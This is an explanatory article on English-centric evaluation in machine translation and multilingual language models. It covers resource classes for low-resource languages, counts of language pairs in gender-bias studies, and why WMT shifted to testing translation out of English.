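# English-centric evaluation in multilingual language technology

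## What is an English-centric evaluation, and what counts as a low-resource language?

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one language into another. Dedicated translation systems do this, as do multilingual language models, which also answer questions, summarise and write in the languages they support. Researchers measure how well a system works in a given language by running it on test material and scoring the output. English has a special place in most of this material, and such testing is usually called "English-centric". The term covers several arrangements that affect results in different ways. "Low-resource", the usual term for the languages tested least, is even less precise.

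### How researchers test a multilingual system

A translation test uses a pair of languages, such as English and German, and each pair has two directions. In translation from English into German, English is the source language and German is the target. In the other direction, the roles swap. A system can do well in one direction and badly in the other, so each score applies to only one direction.

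Test builders collect source sentences and usually pay translators to write a reference translation of each one. The system then translates the same sentences, and either a human judge or a program called an automatic metric evaluates the output. BLEU, the best-known metric, counts the short word sequences that the output shares with the reference. chrF++ relies mostly on sequences of characters, which suits languages whose words take many forms. Newer metrics are neural networks trained on past human ratings, and some need no reference because they compare the output directly with the source. Test organisers now also use LLM judges, which are large language models that grade another system's output.

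All of these stand in for human judgement, which comes in several forms. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), Google's paper on its entries in a metrics competition, describes the ratings that the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) gathered from 2015 to 2024. In direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters score each translation from 0 to 100. Under the MQM scheme, annotators mark individual errors, and a lower total is better. Error span annotation, which WMT introduced in 2024, combines the two. Expert raters mark the errors and their severity, then give an overall score out of 100. Direct assessment has covered nearly 50 language pairs. MQM ratings exist for seven directions, all with English on one side except Japanese into Chinese.

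Developers train metrics on these ratings, so it matters which languages the raters covered. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports how closely its metrics agreed with one another. Two trained metrics, CometKiwi and xCOMET, had a correlation of 0.79 for Czech into Ukrainian. For English into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, their correlation was 0.03, which is effectively no agreement. The organisers used chrF++ instead for Bhojpuri and Maasai. They had no reference translations for Marathi, so they used metrics that don't need them.

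A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method. For language models, the items may be exam questions, reasoning puzzles, or sentences to translate. A parallel test set contains the same sentences in several languages, so it can be used to score translation between any two of them.

### Three ways an evaluation can centre on English

The most obvious case is a translation test in which English is one of the two languages. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Haddow, Bawden and colleagues, 2021) reviewed shared tasks in machine translation, which are competitions where teams run their systems on the same test data and organisers score them. It found that the test sets usually included English and covered other language pairs poorly.

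English is harder to notice when it is the language a test was originally written in. FLORES-101, a parallel test set, consists of English sentences that translators put into 100 other languages. A researcher can use it to test translation from Swahili into Bengali, but the Swahili source and the Bengali reference are both translations of an English sentence. Haddow and colleagues point out that both sides are translationese, text with the traits that set translations apart from original writing, and that neither is a translation of the other. They add that no other data set had comparable coverage. Language model benchmarks are also often translated from English. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 of them in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* and found that 56% of the combinations of dataset and language were translations from English.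 The alternative is to write the items in each language from the start, as was done for the question-answering test TyDiQA.

Another form of English-centric evaluation is a study that covers only English and doesn't say so. For example, a paper might propose a new method for "question answering" but report results only on SQuAD, an English reading test, so its results are about English question answering. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has campaigned against this habit since 2009, as she recounts in *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, published in The Gradient. Her remedy is to "always name the language you're working on", which several researchers independently named the Bender rule in 2019. She proposed an early version in a 2011 article, where she warned that failing to mention English gives the work a false "veneer of language-independence".

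The rule, which Bender acknowledges sounds trivial, exists because English is an unusual language to generalise from. English puts spaces between words, whereas a program for Chinese, Japanese or Thai must often first work out where the words are. English words also change little with grammar, and their order is fairly rigid. A method that relies on any of these properties can look universal until someone tests it on other languages.

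Compliance with the rule varies between conferences. Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, labelled nearly 1,000 articles by hand and trained classifiers to label the rest of a collection of almost 14,000, published up to 2020. Between 30% and 40% of articles at ACL, a leading conference in natural language processing (NLP, the field that builds language technology), did not follow the rule. At LREC, a conference devoted to language resources, 80% to 90% followed it. Unnamed languages also make it hard to count the papers that study English. Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, classified 7,906 recent NLP papers by the languages they study. They counted a paper as English if its abstract named no language but mentioned a well-known English benchmark, and found that 6,152 papers, or 78%, study English alone.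 They used a language model to classify the papers, mostly from titles and abstracts. It matched human labels on 93 of 100 papers, and its errors were mainly on papers that assume English without saying so and on multilingual papers with vague language lists.

An evaluation can be English-centric in one of these ways but not the others. The Swahili–Bengali test uses text originally written in English, but it doesn't test translation into or out of English. A test that scores English translations of German newspaper text involves English only as the target language. Counts of "English-centric" studies therefore depend on which meaning the counters used.

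### Where the criticism came from

In 2009, Bender criticized machine-learning systems that their builders called "language independent" because they contained no hand-written linguistic rules. Bender argued that if developers keep tuning systems on English test sets, nobody can tell whether the systems suit language in general.

A decade later, researchers made the same complaint about cross-lingual word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with the same meaning in different languages lie close together. In *Should All Cross-Lingual Embeddings Speak English?*, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2019) called most recent work in that area "severely Anglocentric". They objected that developers aligned all other languages to English by default, although it was often not the best choice, and tested the result on dictionaries that nearly always had English on one side. Those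 dictionaries made the test easy, since English has far more data than any other language and little inflection. Goran Glavaš and colleagues had already raised the same issue that year and built 28 dictionaries among eight languages.

Anastasopoulos and Neubig went further and made dictionaries for every pairing of 50 languages. Few dictionaries existed between languages other than English, so they had to link those languages through English. For example, the Portuguese word *trabalho* is linked through English *job* and *work* to seven Czech words. Using a third language, usually English, to connect two others is called pivoting, and many translation systems do it with whole sentences. Pivoting loses information when the third language lacks a distinction that the other two make. Greek and Italian have separate forms of *peaceful* for gender and number, but English has only one, so pivoting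 matches Greek singulars with Italian plurals. A filter based on grammatical analysis removed about 60% of the entries in the 2,964 dictionaries to which they could apply it.

### How much English to expect

N languages give N(N − 1) translation directions, because each language can be translated into the N − 1 others. English is the source in N − 1 of these directions and the target in another N − 1, so it is involved in 2/N of them. For those 50 languages, the baseline is therefore 4%.

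| Languages | All directions | Directions with English | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| 50 | 2,450 | 98 | 4% |
| 200 | 39,800 | 398 | 1% |

The dictionaries fit the formula. Anastasopoulos and Neubig report 4,900 in total, of which they added 4,704. That leaves 196 original English ones, exactly 4%. (The totals are twice those in the table, presumably because each direction has a training dictionary and a test dictionary.)

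If a study covered 200 languages, roughly as many as FLORES-200, the successor to FLORES-101, and picked translation directions at random, 1% of them would include English. This is a baseline for the shares that surveys observe, but it treats Icelandic into Fon as equal in importance to Mandarin into English, which few users would accept. A rough correction is to weight by speakers. Bender cites estimates from the language catalogue Ethnologue of 379 million first-language and 753 million second-language English speakers, about one person in seven worldwide. If two people are picked at random, exactly one of them speaks English about a quarter of the time. Real demand for translation does not follow random meetings either, since so much published text is in English. But a share far above a quarter needs some explanation other than the number of English speakers.

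### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language has little digital text, few labelled datasets and few tools, however many people speak it. Labelled datasets contain text to which people have added the answers a system should learn, such as translations or grammatical tags.

Researchers call very different languages low-resource. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 NLP papers and found the label applied to 1,073 languages, which have from a few hundred to over a billion speakers each. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) repeats a list of languages that papers had called low-resourced for particular tasks, including Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Dutch, and suggests that the papers' authors used a personal scale or a comparison with English.

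The most common remedy is the scale in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper places 2,485 languages on two axes, unlabelled text and labelled data, and divides them into six groups. It measures unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages. It measures labelled data by the number of datasets in the catalogues of two distributors, the LDC in the United States and ELRA in Europe, counting each dataset once regardless of size.

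| Class | Name | Resources | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost none | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
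| 4 | Underdogs | Text on a par with class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Vietnamese, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Researchers usually merge the six classes into fewer groups. *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual document search, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, 3 as mid-resource, and 4 and 5 as high-resource. It counts a language without a class as low-resource if fewer than one million sentence pairs are publicly available, the threshold used by Meta's NLLB translation project. But *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) puts most low-resourced languages in classes 0 to 3, so class 3 languages such as Indonesian and Ukrainian may or may not count as low-resource, depending on the paper.

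### Speakers and resources come apart

Joshi and colleagues open by comparing Dutch and Somali. The difference in native speakers was modest, with about 29 million for Dutch and 18 million for Somali. But Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500, and the two catalogues listed 69 items for Dutch and 2 for Somali.

Parallel text follows the same pattern. In the largest public collection, Haddow and colleagues counted 280 million English–French sentence pairs in 2021, about one for each of the 267 million native speakers of French. English–Burmese had 0.7 million pairs for some 30 million speakers, and English–Fon had 35,000 pairs for 2 million. Fon is spoken in Benin, where French is the official language, and it had more parallel text with French than with English, so a researcher who looks only for data paired with English would underestimate how much exists.

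Languages with more speakers tend to have more resources, but the link is loose. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on their presence in text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel data, and found a rank correlation of 0.46 with the number of speakers. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their size would predict because institutions and communities invested in them. Malay has some 250 million speakers by the broadest count but scores only 24, largely because researchers file most data from the Malay-speaking world under the code for Indonesian, which ranks eleventh.

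### The 2020 classes have aged

Some problems with the classes date from their creation. They relied on the LDC and ELRA catalogues, which charge for many datasets, and researchers with little money seldom publish there. In *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) added datasets from the free repository Hugging Face and reclassified the languages. Of the 87 languages that changed class, 84 moved up, including Welsh, from class 1 to 3, and Azerbaijani, from 1 to 4. The paper also found very different languages in the same class. Gujarati, with 56 million native speakers and support in Google Translate and Facebook, shared class 1 with Gorontalo, an endangered Indonesian language with one million speakers and support in neither.

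Relying on Wikipedia is the other weak point. *Natural language processing for African languages* argues that the size of a language's Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text exists in that language, and proposes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a better gauge. Microsoft researchers Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) also use web text in *BYOL*, their work on adding languages to existing models. They note that the 2020 scale predates modern language models, and instead sort languages by the number of words in a cleaned web collection. Languages with up to 5 million words are extremely low-resource, those with up to 2 billion are low-resource, those with up to 100 billion are mid-resource, and the rest are high-resource. By this measure, Icelandic has a strong web presence, while Saraiki and Kituba, each with millions of speakers, are poorly represented.

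The old scale still puts languages in roughly the right order, which is a fair reason to keep using it, as Uppadhyay and colleagues did for their audit. When Massoud and Ahmadi compared two languages from different classes, the one in the higher class had the higher score in 96% of cases. The label is much less informative within a class. The six classes account for only 61% of the variance in the scores, and scores in class 0 alone range from 0 to 60. About 12% of the languages in class 0 have none of the resources that the index tracks and 41% have only a grammar or a dictionary, but 47% appear in at least one text collection, model or other digital resource.

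## How often do translation studies include English, and which language pairs dominate?

English appears in most of the translation studies that reviewers have counted, and in every study in one collection. It is paired most often with German in research on gender bias, and with Japanese and Chinese in research on academic writing. Nobody seems to have counted the language pairs in translation research as a whole, so the evidence comes from reviews of particular topics. The most detailed count covers studies of gender bias, the tendency of translation systems to default to masculine forms or to follow stereotypes about who does which job.

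### The count from gender-bias research

The Finnish pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she". In February 2025, DeepL and Google Translate translated two Finnish sentences that both begin with *hän* as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, their review of how researchers have addressed such errors.

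The team searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of more than 100,000 language technology papers that includes the WMT proceedings. They looked for titles and abstracts that combined a translation term with "gender" (168 papers) or "bias" (140 papers), and last ran the search on 11 December 2024. They checked the 308 results by hand and discarded 175. Some of these used "bias" in an unrelated statistical sense, and others dealt with the grammatical gender of words for objects instead of people. The remaining 133 papers date from 2016 to 2024, and most appeared after 2019.

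Two authors split the 133 papers evenly and recorded 11 features of each, including the languages studied. They settled borderline cases together. Some features require judgement, such as whether a paper engages with the social side of bias, but the languages are usually easy to identify.

| Language pair | Papers | Share of 133 |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 58 | 44% |
| English–French | 47 | 35% |
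| English–Spanish | 46 | 35% |
| Any one pair outside the top 25 | 1 or 2 | Under 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can test several pairs. The top three pairs appear 151 times in 133 papers, so at least nine papers tested more than one of them, and the overlap is probably much larger. Adding the counts therefore doesn't show how many papers used at least one of the three, which could be as few as 58 if every paper on French or Spanish also tested German.

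The figures for the rarest pairs need similar care. A paper that tests 50 pairs adds one to the count of each, so a few broad papers could account for much of the list of pairs with one or two studies, even if few of those pairs had a paper of their own.

Savoldi and colleagues report that most papers involve English, usually as the source language, and that most concentrate on well-supported Indo-European languages. They give no exact share for English. They acknowledge that they covered only peer-reviewed papers in the ACL Anthology, though they also checked the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, and found one relevant paper. Their search would still have missed work in regional journals, where studies of less common pairs might be more likely to appear.

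### Test sets carry their languages with them

Of the 133 papers, 51 propose a way to reduce gender bias. To test a method, researchers need sentences whose correct translation depends on a person's gender, and a way to check the result. Making such a test set is slow and requires people who know both languages well, so researchers often reuse an existing one, which then determines the languages they study. Savoldi and colleagues list 11 popular test sets.

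| Test set | Year | Languages paired with English | Origin of the sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | 2018 | Korean (into English) | Templates |
| WinoMT | 2019 | Arabic, Czech, French, German, Hebrew, Italian, Polish, Russian | Templates |
| Occupation test set | 2019 | Spanish | Templates |
| Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus | 2019 | Arabic | Film and TV subtitles |
| MuST-SHE | 2020 | French, Italian, Spanish | TED talks |
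| SimpleGen | 2021 | German, Spanish | Templates |
| BUG | 2021 | None (English text only) | Wikipedia, medical text |
| MT-GenEval | 2022 | Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish | Wikipedia |
| GeNTE | 2023 | Italian | European Parliament |
| Multilingual HolisticBias | 2023 | 50 pairs, both directions | Templates |
| MiTTenS | 2024 | 26 languages, both directions | Templates and natural text |

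(The review's entry for WinoMT also lists English as a target language, presumably a misprint for Spanish.)

None of the 11 datasets contains a pair without English, and seven cover only translation from English. Until 2023, the other languages were all European except Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi and Korean. MiTTenS added languages such as Amharic, Assamese, Bhojpuri, Lingala and Luganda, but it came out in the last year the review covers, so few of the 133 papers could have used it.

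Each test set's design limits how far other researchers can extend it. WinoMT consists of English sentences about people in various occupations. It needs no reference translations, because a program analyses the translated words to determine whether the system used a masculine or feminine form. Adding a language is therefore easy if a tool for analysing its grammar already exists.

Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) at Amazon built MT-GenEval from realistic sentences in which a person's gender is clear, with counterfactual versions that swap the gender. They describe its targets as "eight widely-spoken languages", and adding a ninth would require new translations of every item.

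Other sets are limited by the text they use. *MuST-SHE*, from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), draws on TED talks and covers three Romance languages. For GeNTE, FBK took 1,500 sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates. Europarl contains only languages of the European Union, so extending GeNTE to Hindi or Swahili would mean translating the sentences. FBK's location probably also helps explain why four of the nine narrower test sets include Italian, the most for any language unless WinoMT's misprint does stand for Spanish.

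Test sets can't be the whole explanation, though. German appears in only three of those nine and still leads the count of papers, while Italian is not among the top three pairs. Other factors must favour German, and they also operate outside gender research. *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation* (2026), for instance, studies how language models use example translations. It covers five pairs, all of which join English with a European language. The data span 16 combinations of subject area and language pair, of which five are English–German and five English–French. Most of these came from collections that two earlier papers had used.

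A test set can also have the same imbalance as the larger collection it comes from. *ACADATA* (2025) is a collection of academic text in several languages, and its test set consists of the collection's most common language pairs. English is on one side of 2,738 of the 2,972 test items (92%), and English–Spanish alone accounts for 73%. Catalan–Spanish, the largest pair without English, has 188 items.

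The pattern has continued since the gender review closed. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) proposed a new scheme for marking up gender in translations, and the language pair was again English to Italian.

### How much does the subject of gender skew the count?

A study of gender bias needs translations in which the system must choose a gender. The English sentence "The professor helped the kid" doesn't indicate either person's gender, but a Spanish translation usually has to pick *profesor* or *profesora*, and *niño* or *niña*. German, French and Italian force similar choices, whereas Chinese nouns have no masculine and feminine forms. German and the Romance languages are therefore overrepresented in the gender review compared with translation research generally, and languages such as Chinese and Japanese are underrepresented.

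The need for a gendered target doesn't explain why the other language is nearly always English. Finnish also leaves gender open, so a Finnish–Spanish test would serve the same purpose. A study can also use two languages that both mark gender. Savoldi and colleagues tried an Italian sentence in which a man says he has wanted to be *un ballerino sexy*, "a sexy dancer", in a music video since he was a boy. In August 2024, DeepL and Google Translate both translated the dancer as a woman in German, although the Italian is plainly masculine, while ChatGPT and Gemini got it right. The team cites the example as evidence that gender bias can also occur between languages with similar grammar.

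The subject also doesn't explain which gendered languages researchers choose. In *Current State-of-the-Art of Bias Detection and Mitigation in Machine Translation*, Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki (2024) looked for research on African and European languages. They searched Web of Science for "machine translation" and "bias", which gave 402 results, and kept papers that named a language from a list they had generated with ChatGPT. Relevant ACL Anthology papers were missing, so they searched there too and assessed the first five pages of results. They ended up with 25 papers for European languages and 9 for African ones.

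German and Spanish each appear in 14 of these 34 papers, and French in 7. The table lists English for 27 (79%), which is almost certainly too low. It lists a paper by Habash and colleagues under Arabic alone, although Savoldi and colleagues describe that team's corpus as English–Arabic. It lists another, by Kocmi and colleagues, under Czech, German, Polish and Russian, but that paper used WinoMT, whose sentences are in English. Adding these two raises the share to 85%. Bender's rule targets this habit of leaving English unnamed.

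The only African languages in the table are Arabic, in five papers, and Yoruba, in one. Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki point out that Amharic, Tigrinya, Kabyle, Somali and Hausa are absent. All five have grammatical gender, so translating into them involves the same kind of choice about gender as translating into Spanish. They are missing more because of limited resources than because of the research question.

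The search also found some papers unrelated to gender, because "bias" has several meanings. Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki group three of them under exposure bias, which arises because a system usually learns to predict each next word from the correct earlier ones, but in use has to build on its own earlier words, mistakes included. All three papers tested English and German. This is a very small sample, but it suggests that German's lead doesn't depend on its grammar.

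The review has weaknesses as evidence about English because it is small and its search for African and European languages was unlikely to find studies of, say, Korean and Japanese. It also counts languages instead of pairs, so its 14 papers on German are not directly comparable with the 58 on English–German, although the shares are close (41% and 44%).

### Social-bias tests for language models

*Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviews 106 papers, published up to the end of 2024, on whether multilingual language models treat social groups unequally. The tests in these papers cover 24 social dimensions, including gender, race and nationality. Few of the tests involve translation as a task. The papers contain 124 benchmarks, and Gamboa, Feng and Lee split the multilingual ones by language to get 376 single-language tests in 67 languages.

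| Language | Tests | Share of 376 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 30 | 8.0% |
| Spanish | 28 | 7.4% |
| French | 24 | 6.4% |
| German | 24 | 6.4% |
| Arabic | 20 | 5.3% |

These five languages account for a third of the tests. Of the 376 tests, 242 (64%) are in Indo-European languages and 263 (70%) are in languages of resource classes 4 and 5. The survey can't show how dominant English is because it searched for multilingual research and for languages other than English.

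The paper shows that the same western European languages remain near the top when languages no longer need grammatical gender to be included. Chinese overtakes them, which fits the idea that a focus on gender lowers its ranking. The paper links the choice of languages to wealth, as most tests outside English are in languages of economically developed countries. Of the 35 most widely spoken languages, five have no test, including Hausa and Javanese, and nine others have fewer than five, including Swahili and Persian.

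### Counts of translation research beyond bias

Different language pairs dominate research on how scholars use translation tools. Bowker, Ayeni and Kulczycki (2023), in *Linguistic privilege and marginalization in scholarly communication*, searched nine databases with queries in English, French, Spanish and Polish. They screened 766 records and kept 40 studies of machine translation for reading, finding or writing academic work. Some measured translation quality, some built new tools, and others reported what researchers said about their habits.

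All 40 studies are coded as involving English, although one names no specific languages. The most frequent partners are Japanese and Chinese. English is the target in 25 studies and the source in only 9, the reverse of the usual direction. Three studies cover both directions, and the other three use several languages. These counts aren't exact, because the report's overview table lists English as the source in a study by Neves and colleagues, while its appendix lists it as the target. The typical pair and direction reflect the purpose of these tools, since many scholars write in their own language and need to publish in English.

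Bowker and colleagues found a low-resource language in ten of the studies, and their examples include Bulgarian, Indonesian and Thai.

The broadest count comes from AlGhamedi (2024), whose *Constraints to Neural Machine Translation Quality, Human and Automated Evaluation* reviews 51 journal articles from 2018 to 2024 on the quality of neural machine translation in any subject area. The articles cover 89 language pairs. English is the most common source and target language, followed by Chinese as a source and by Chinese and Modern Standard Arabic as targets.

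AlGhamedi doesn't report the share of pairs that include English, but the review's tables of BLEU scores give a rough idea. Of the 79 results in those tables, 52 (66%) involve English, 30 as the target language and 22 as the source. That share is much lower than in the other reviews, but still far above the quarter or so expected from the number of English speakers.

Of the 27 results without English, seven are translations from Arabic dialects into Modern Standard Arabic, and another six come from a single paper by Nguyen and colleagues that pairs Korean with Japanese, French and Spanish. Most of the rest pair neighbouring languages, such as Thai and Burmese or Kazakh and Russian. The BLEU tables contain no English–French results, although English–French is the second most common pair in gender research.

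Part of this variety comes from AlGhamedi's choice of sources. The review left out conference proceedings, which publish much of the work on machine translation. One of its three databases was the Saudi Digital Library, which may have raised the number of articles on Arabic. A review of conference papers would probably find more English and fewer regional pairs.

Liu, Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation*, studied how systems translate English expressions such as "spill the beans". To get human ratings from many years, they chose the four most frequently used WMT pairs from 2017 to 2024, which were English into Czech, German, Chinese and Russian. They needed English source sentences, so the list can't show how often other languages served as the source.

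For their other experiments they translated English into seven languages, adding Spanish, Japanese and Turkish. They chose languages from several major families, but only ones that their translation systems and automatic metrics supported. This is sensible for one study, since scores for an unsupported language would be unreliable. But if every team does the same, languages without good metrics will stay out of the results.

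The WMT list contains no Romance language, so the high ranks of French and Spanish in the gender review are weak evidence about translation research in general. German is on both lists. Older research also centres on English. *Tradução automática*, which mapped publications on machine translation from 1956 to 2019, found that they clustered around three themes: translation systems, statistical translation and the English language. It relied on keywords, titles and abstracts, so it can't show which languages the researchers paired with English.

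## Why are so many studies run in one direction, out of English?

Most gender-bias studies translate out of English, while most research on academic writing translates into it. In both fields, the subject partly determines the direction. The general translation task at WMT has no such constraint, because its organisers want to measure translation quality across many languages and kinds of text. They choose the directions each year, and since 2024 they have chosen none into English.

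### WMT's directions since 2019

The general task began as a competition in translating news. In 2019 it included two pairs without English, German–Czech and German–French, but it still tested most English pairs both ways. *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023) describes a task that also did so. Twelve of its 14 directions paired English with Chinese, German, Hebrew, Japanese, Russian and Ukrainian, each tested both ways. The other two were English into Czech and Czech into Ukrainian.

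WMT (2024) announced a shift in focus to translation from English and between other languages, "avoiding evaluation on X-to-English", where X is any other language. The announcement gives no reason. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) list the 11 resulting directions in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

| Year | Out of English | Into English | Without English | Total | Source languages |
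|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 8 |
| 2024 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 2025 | 28 | 0 | 3 | 31 | 3 |
| 2026 | 19 | 0 | 4 | 23 | 3 |

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) give the 2025 total as 30 in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, presumably counting Serbian once although their list has it twice, once in each of its scripts. Only 16 of the directions were in the main competition. The other 15, all out of English, were in a new section that the organisers scored only with automatic metrics.

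In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) invited teams in March to enter up to 20 language pairs. The organisers then added English into Traditional Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian, and the task page now lists 23 directions (WMT, 2026). The four without English are Czech into German, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, and Chinese into Japanese. In July, the organisers removed English–Japanese and English–Korean from a companion competition for automatic metrics, which uses the same data, because they could not get human ratings for Korean and were unsure about Japanese (WMT, 2026). That left 21 directions in the metrics competition, 17 of them from English.

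English is the source in 83% of the 23 directions. The directions involve 20 languages, counting the two Chinese scripts as one, so English would be the source in 5% of them if the organisers had drawn directions among those languages at random.

When the organisers stopped testing translation into English, they also lost most of their other source languages. In 2023, systems translated from Chinese, Czech, German, Hebrew, Japanese, Russian and Ukrainian as well as English, but in 2024 and 2025 they translated only from Czech, English and Japanese. For 2026 the organisers replaced Japanese-to-Chinese translation with Chinese-to-Japanese, so Chinese returned as a source language and Japanese dropped out.

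WMT also runs separate competitions for Arabic with Asian languages, Chinese with Southeast Asian languages, Indic languages and creoles. Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), a volunteer-edited page with the conference programme, gives an idea of what teams entered. In the Arabic–Asian competition, some teams translated between Arabic and Hindi or Bengali, but two entries were for Arabic–English. Indic entries often paired English with languages of north-eastern India, such as Assamese, Bodo, Kokborok and Manipuri. Some of these smaller competitions still include translation into English, with one team working from Réunion Creole and several subtitle teams from Chinese.

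### One English collection serves every target language

WMT's organisers only use source texts originally written in the source language, because translated sources distort the scores. Each source language therefore needs its own supply of text. The organisers also want that text to be free to republish, spread over several kinds of writing, and recent, since language models may already have trained on anything older. In 2023, Kocmi and colleagues called the search for such text "incredibly difficult".

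English text is the easiest to find. In 2023 the organisers collected public posts from the social network Mastodon and found enough only in English and German. For Japanese they used product descriptions and search advertisements from two companies. Their Hebrew news came from an Israeli language-technology association and was a year older than the news in the other languages. They tried Mastodon again in 2024, but Kocmi and colleagues report that there were too few good posts in Czech and Japanese, so only systems translating from English were tested on social media text.

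The English collection for 2025 contains about 46,000 words, and the organisers could reuse it for each direction out of English. Testing the main competition's 13 English directions in reverse would have required 13 such collections, including one in Bhojpuri and one in Maasai. Reusing the English text saves the organisers the work of finding and checking text, but not of translating it, because each direction needs its own reference translation either way. For 2026, WMT planned to run many pairs without human references, so finding text has become a larger share of the remaining work.

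The organisers say some languages cover fewer kinds of writing because text is scarce. Scarcity may also determine the direction of translation. This is an inference, but the case of Czech supports it. Czech is the source language in three of the four 2026 pairs without English. Charles University in Prague, which helps to organise and sponsor the task, runs a translation service called Charles Translator. With users' consent, the university has passed on real messages, many of them between Czech and Ukrainian speakers. WMT could therefore test a source language other than English because a partner already had suitable text.

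Reusing one collection makes many results depend on a few documents. The English side of the 2025 test contains 113 documents, and 62 of them are short speech clips. All 14 news articles are opinion pieces, which the organisers chose for their more complex style. The literary portion consists of the first two chapters of one amateur story from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. If that story happens to suit one system, the system gains an advantage in every target language. *An Analysis of Source-Side Diversity in Machine Translation Evaluation*, by Esther Ploeger and colleagues at WMT 2026, examines the variety of source texts.

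### Raters and sponsors

Human evaluation needs people who can read the source and judge the translation. In 2024 most of the raters were native speakers of the target language who also knew the source language well. Kocmi and colleagues write that they increasingly need professional translators because machine output is now so good that its errors are hard to spot.

The organisers had four raters for English into Icelandic, all paid translators with 10 to 25 years of experience. Applying the same hiring rule to Icelandic into English would require native English speakers who read Icelandic at a professional level, and there are far fewer of them than Icelanders who read English. The organisers state whom they hire, but the link between hiring and the direction of translation is an inference. A shortage of raters can also affect translation out of English, as happened with Korean in 2026.

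Another reason is that companies and institutes pay for the translation and rating of particular language pairs, so the organisers can't easily run a direction that no sponsor wants.

### Is translation into English nearly solved?

Many researchers believe that systems already translate into English so well that further tests would reveal little. Language models have trained on far more English than any other language, so they rarely write it badly. WMT may have dropped translation into English for this reason, although its 2024 announcement did not say so.

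The 2023 results fit the idea. Raters judged the professional reference translation from Chinese into English worse than most of the machine translations. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did well overall but ranked below dedicated translation systems when translating from English into Czech and Russian, where writing in the target language seemed to be the harder part.

The organisers have also moved away from easy tests. In 2024 the best systems translated English into Latin American Spanish almost flawlessly, and the organisers dropped that direction the next year. The 2025 findings paper is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". That year the organisers used a program that predicts, from the source text alone, how badly systems will translate a document, and they kept the documents it predicted would be translated worst. They could do this only for news, speech and social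 media, because they had too little text of the other kinds to discard any.

But the fact that tests into English are too easy is a weak reason to drop them. When tests out of English became too easy, WMT mainly responded by finding harder texts, and that would also work for tests into English.

The evidence that translation into English is easy also comes from well-supported languages such as Chinese. We can infer little from it about the languages added in 2026, including Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Scandinavia, and Ladin and Ligurian, two minority languages of Italy. A system may write perfect English and still misunderstand a Ligurian sentence, and the general task can't test for this because it has no Ligurian source texts.

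### What one direction misses

The two directions of a language pair are different tests, as the translation of gender shows. The source sentence may state a person's gender, leave it open, or mark it in a way that the target language also uses, and the system has to handle each case differently.

| Direction | Source sentence | What the system has to do | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English into Spanish | "The doctor finished her shift" | Find the gender in *her* and put it on the noun: *la doctora* | *el doctor* |
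| Finnish into English | *Hän* is a doctor | Leave the gender open or offer alternatives | "He is a doctor" |
| Italian into German | A man who wants to be *un ballerino* | Keep the masculine form: *Tänzer* | *Tänzerin*, a female dancer |

Tests out of English always start from an English sentence, so a system that gets the Spanish endings right in them can still invent a gender when it translates from Finnish. The Italian case tests whether a system preserves gender in translation, and DeepL and Google Translate both failed it in the example that Savoldi and colleagues published. A system that translates through English could easily make this mistake because "dancer" fits both men and women, though the two systems may have failed for other reasons.

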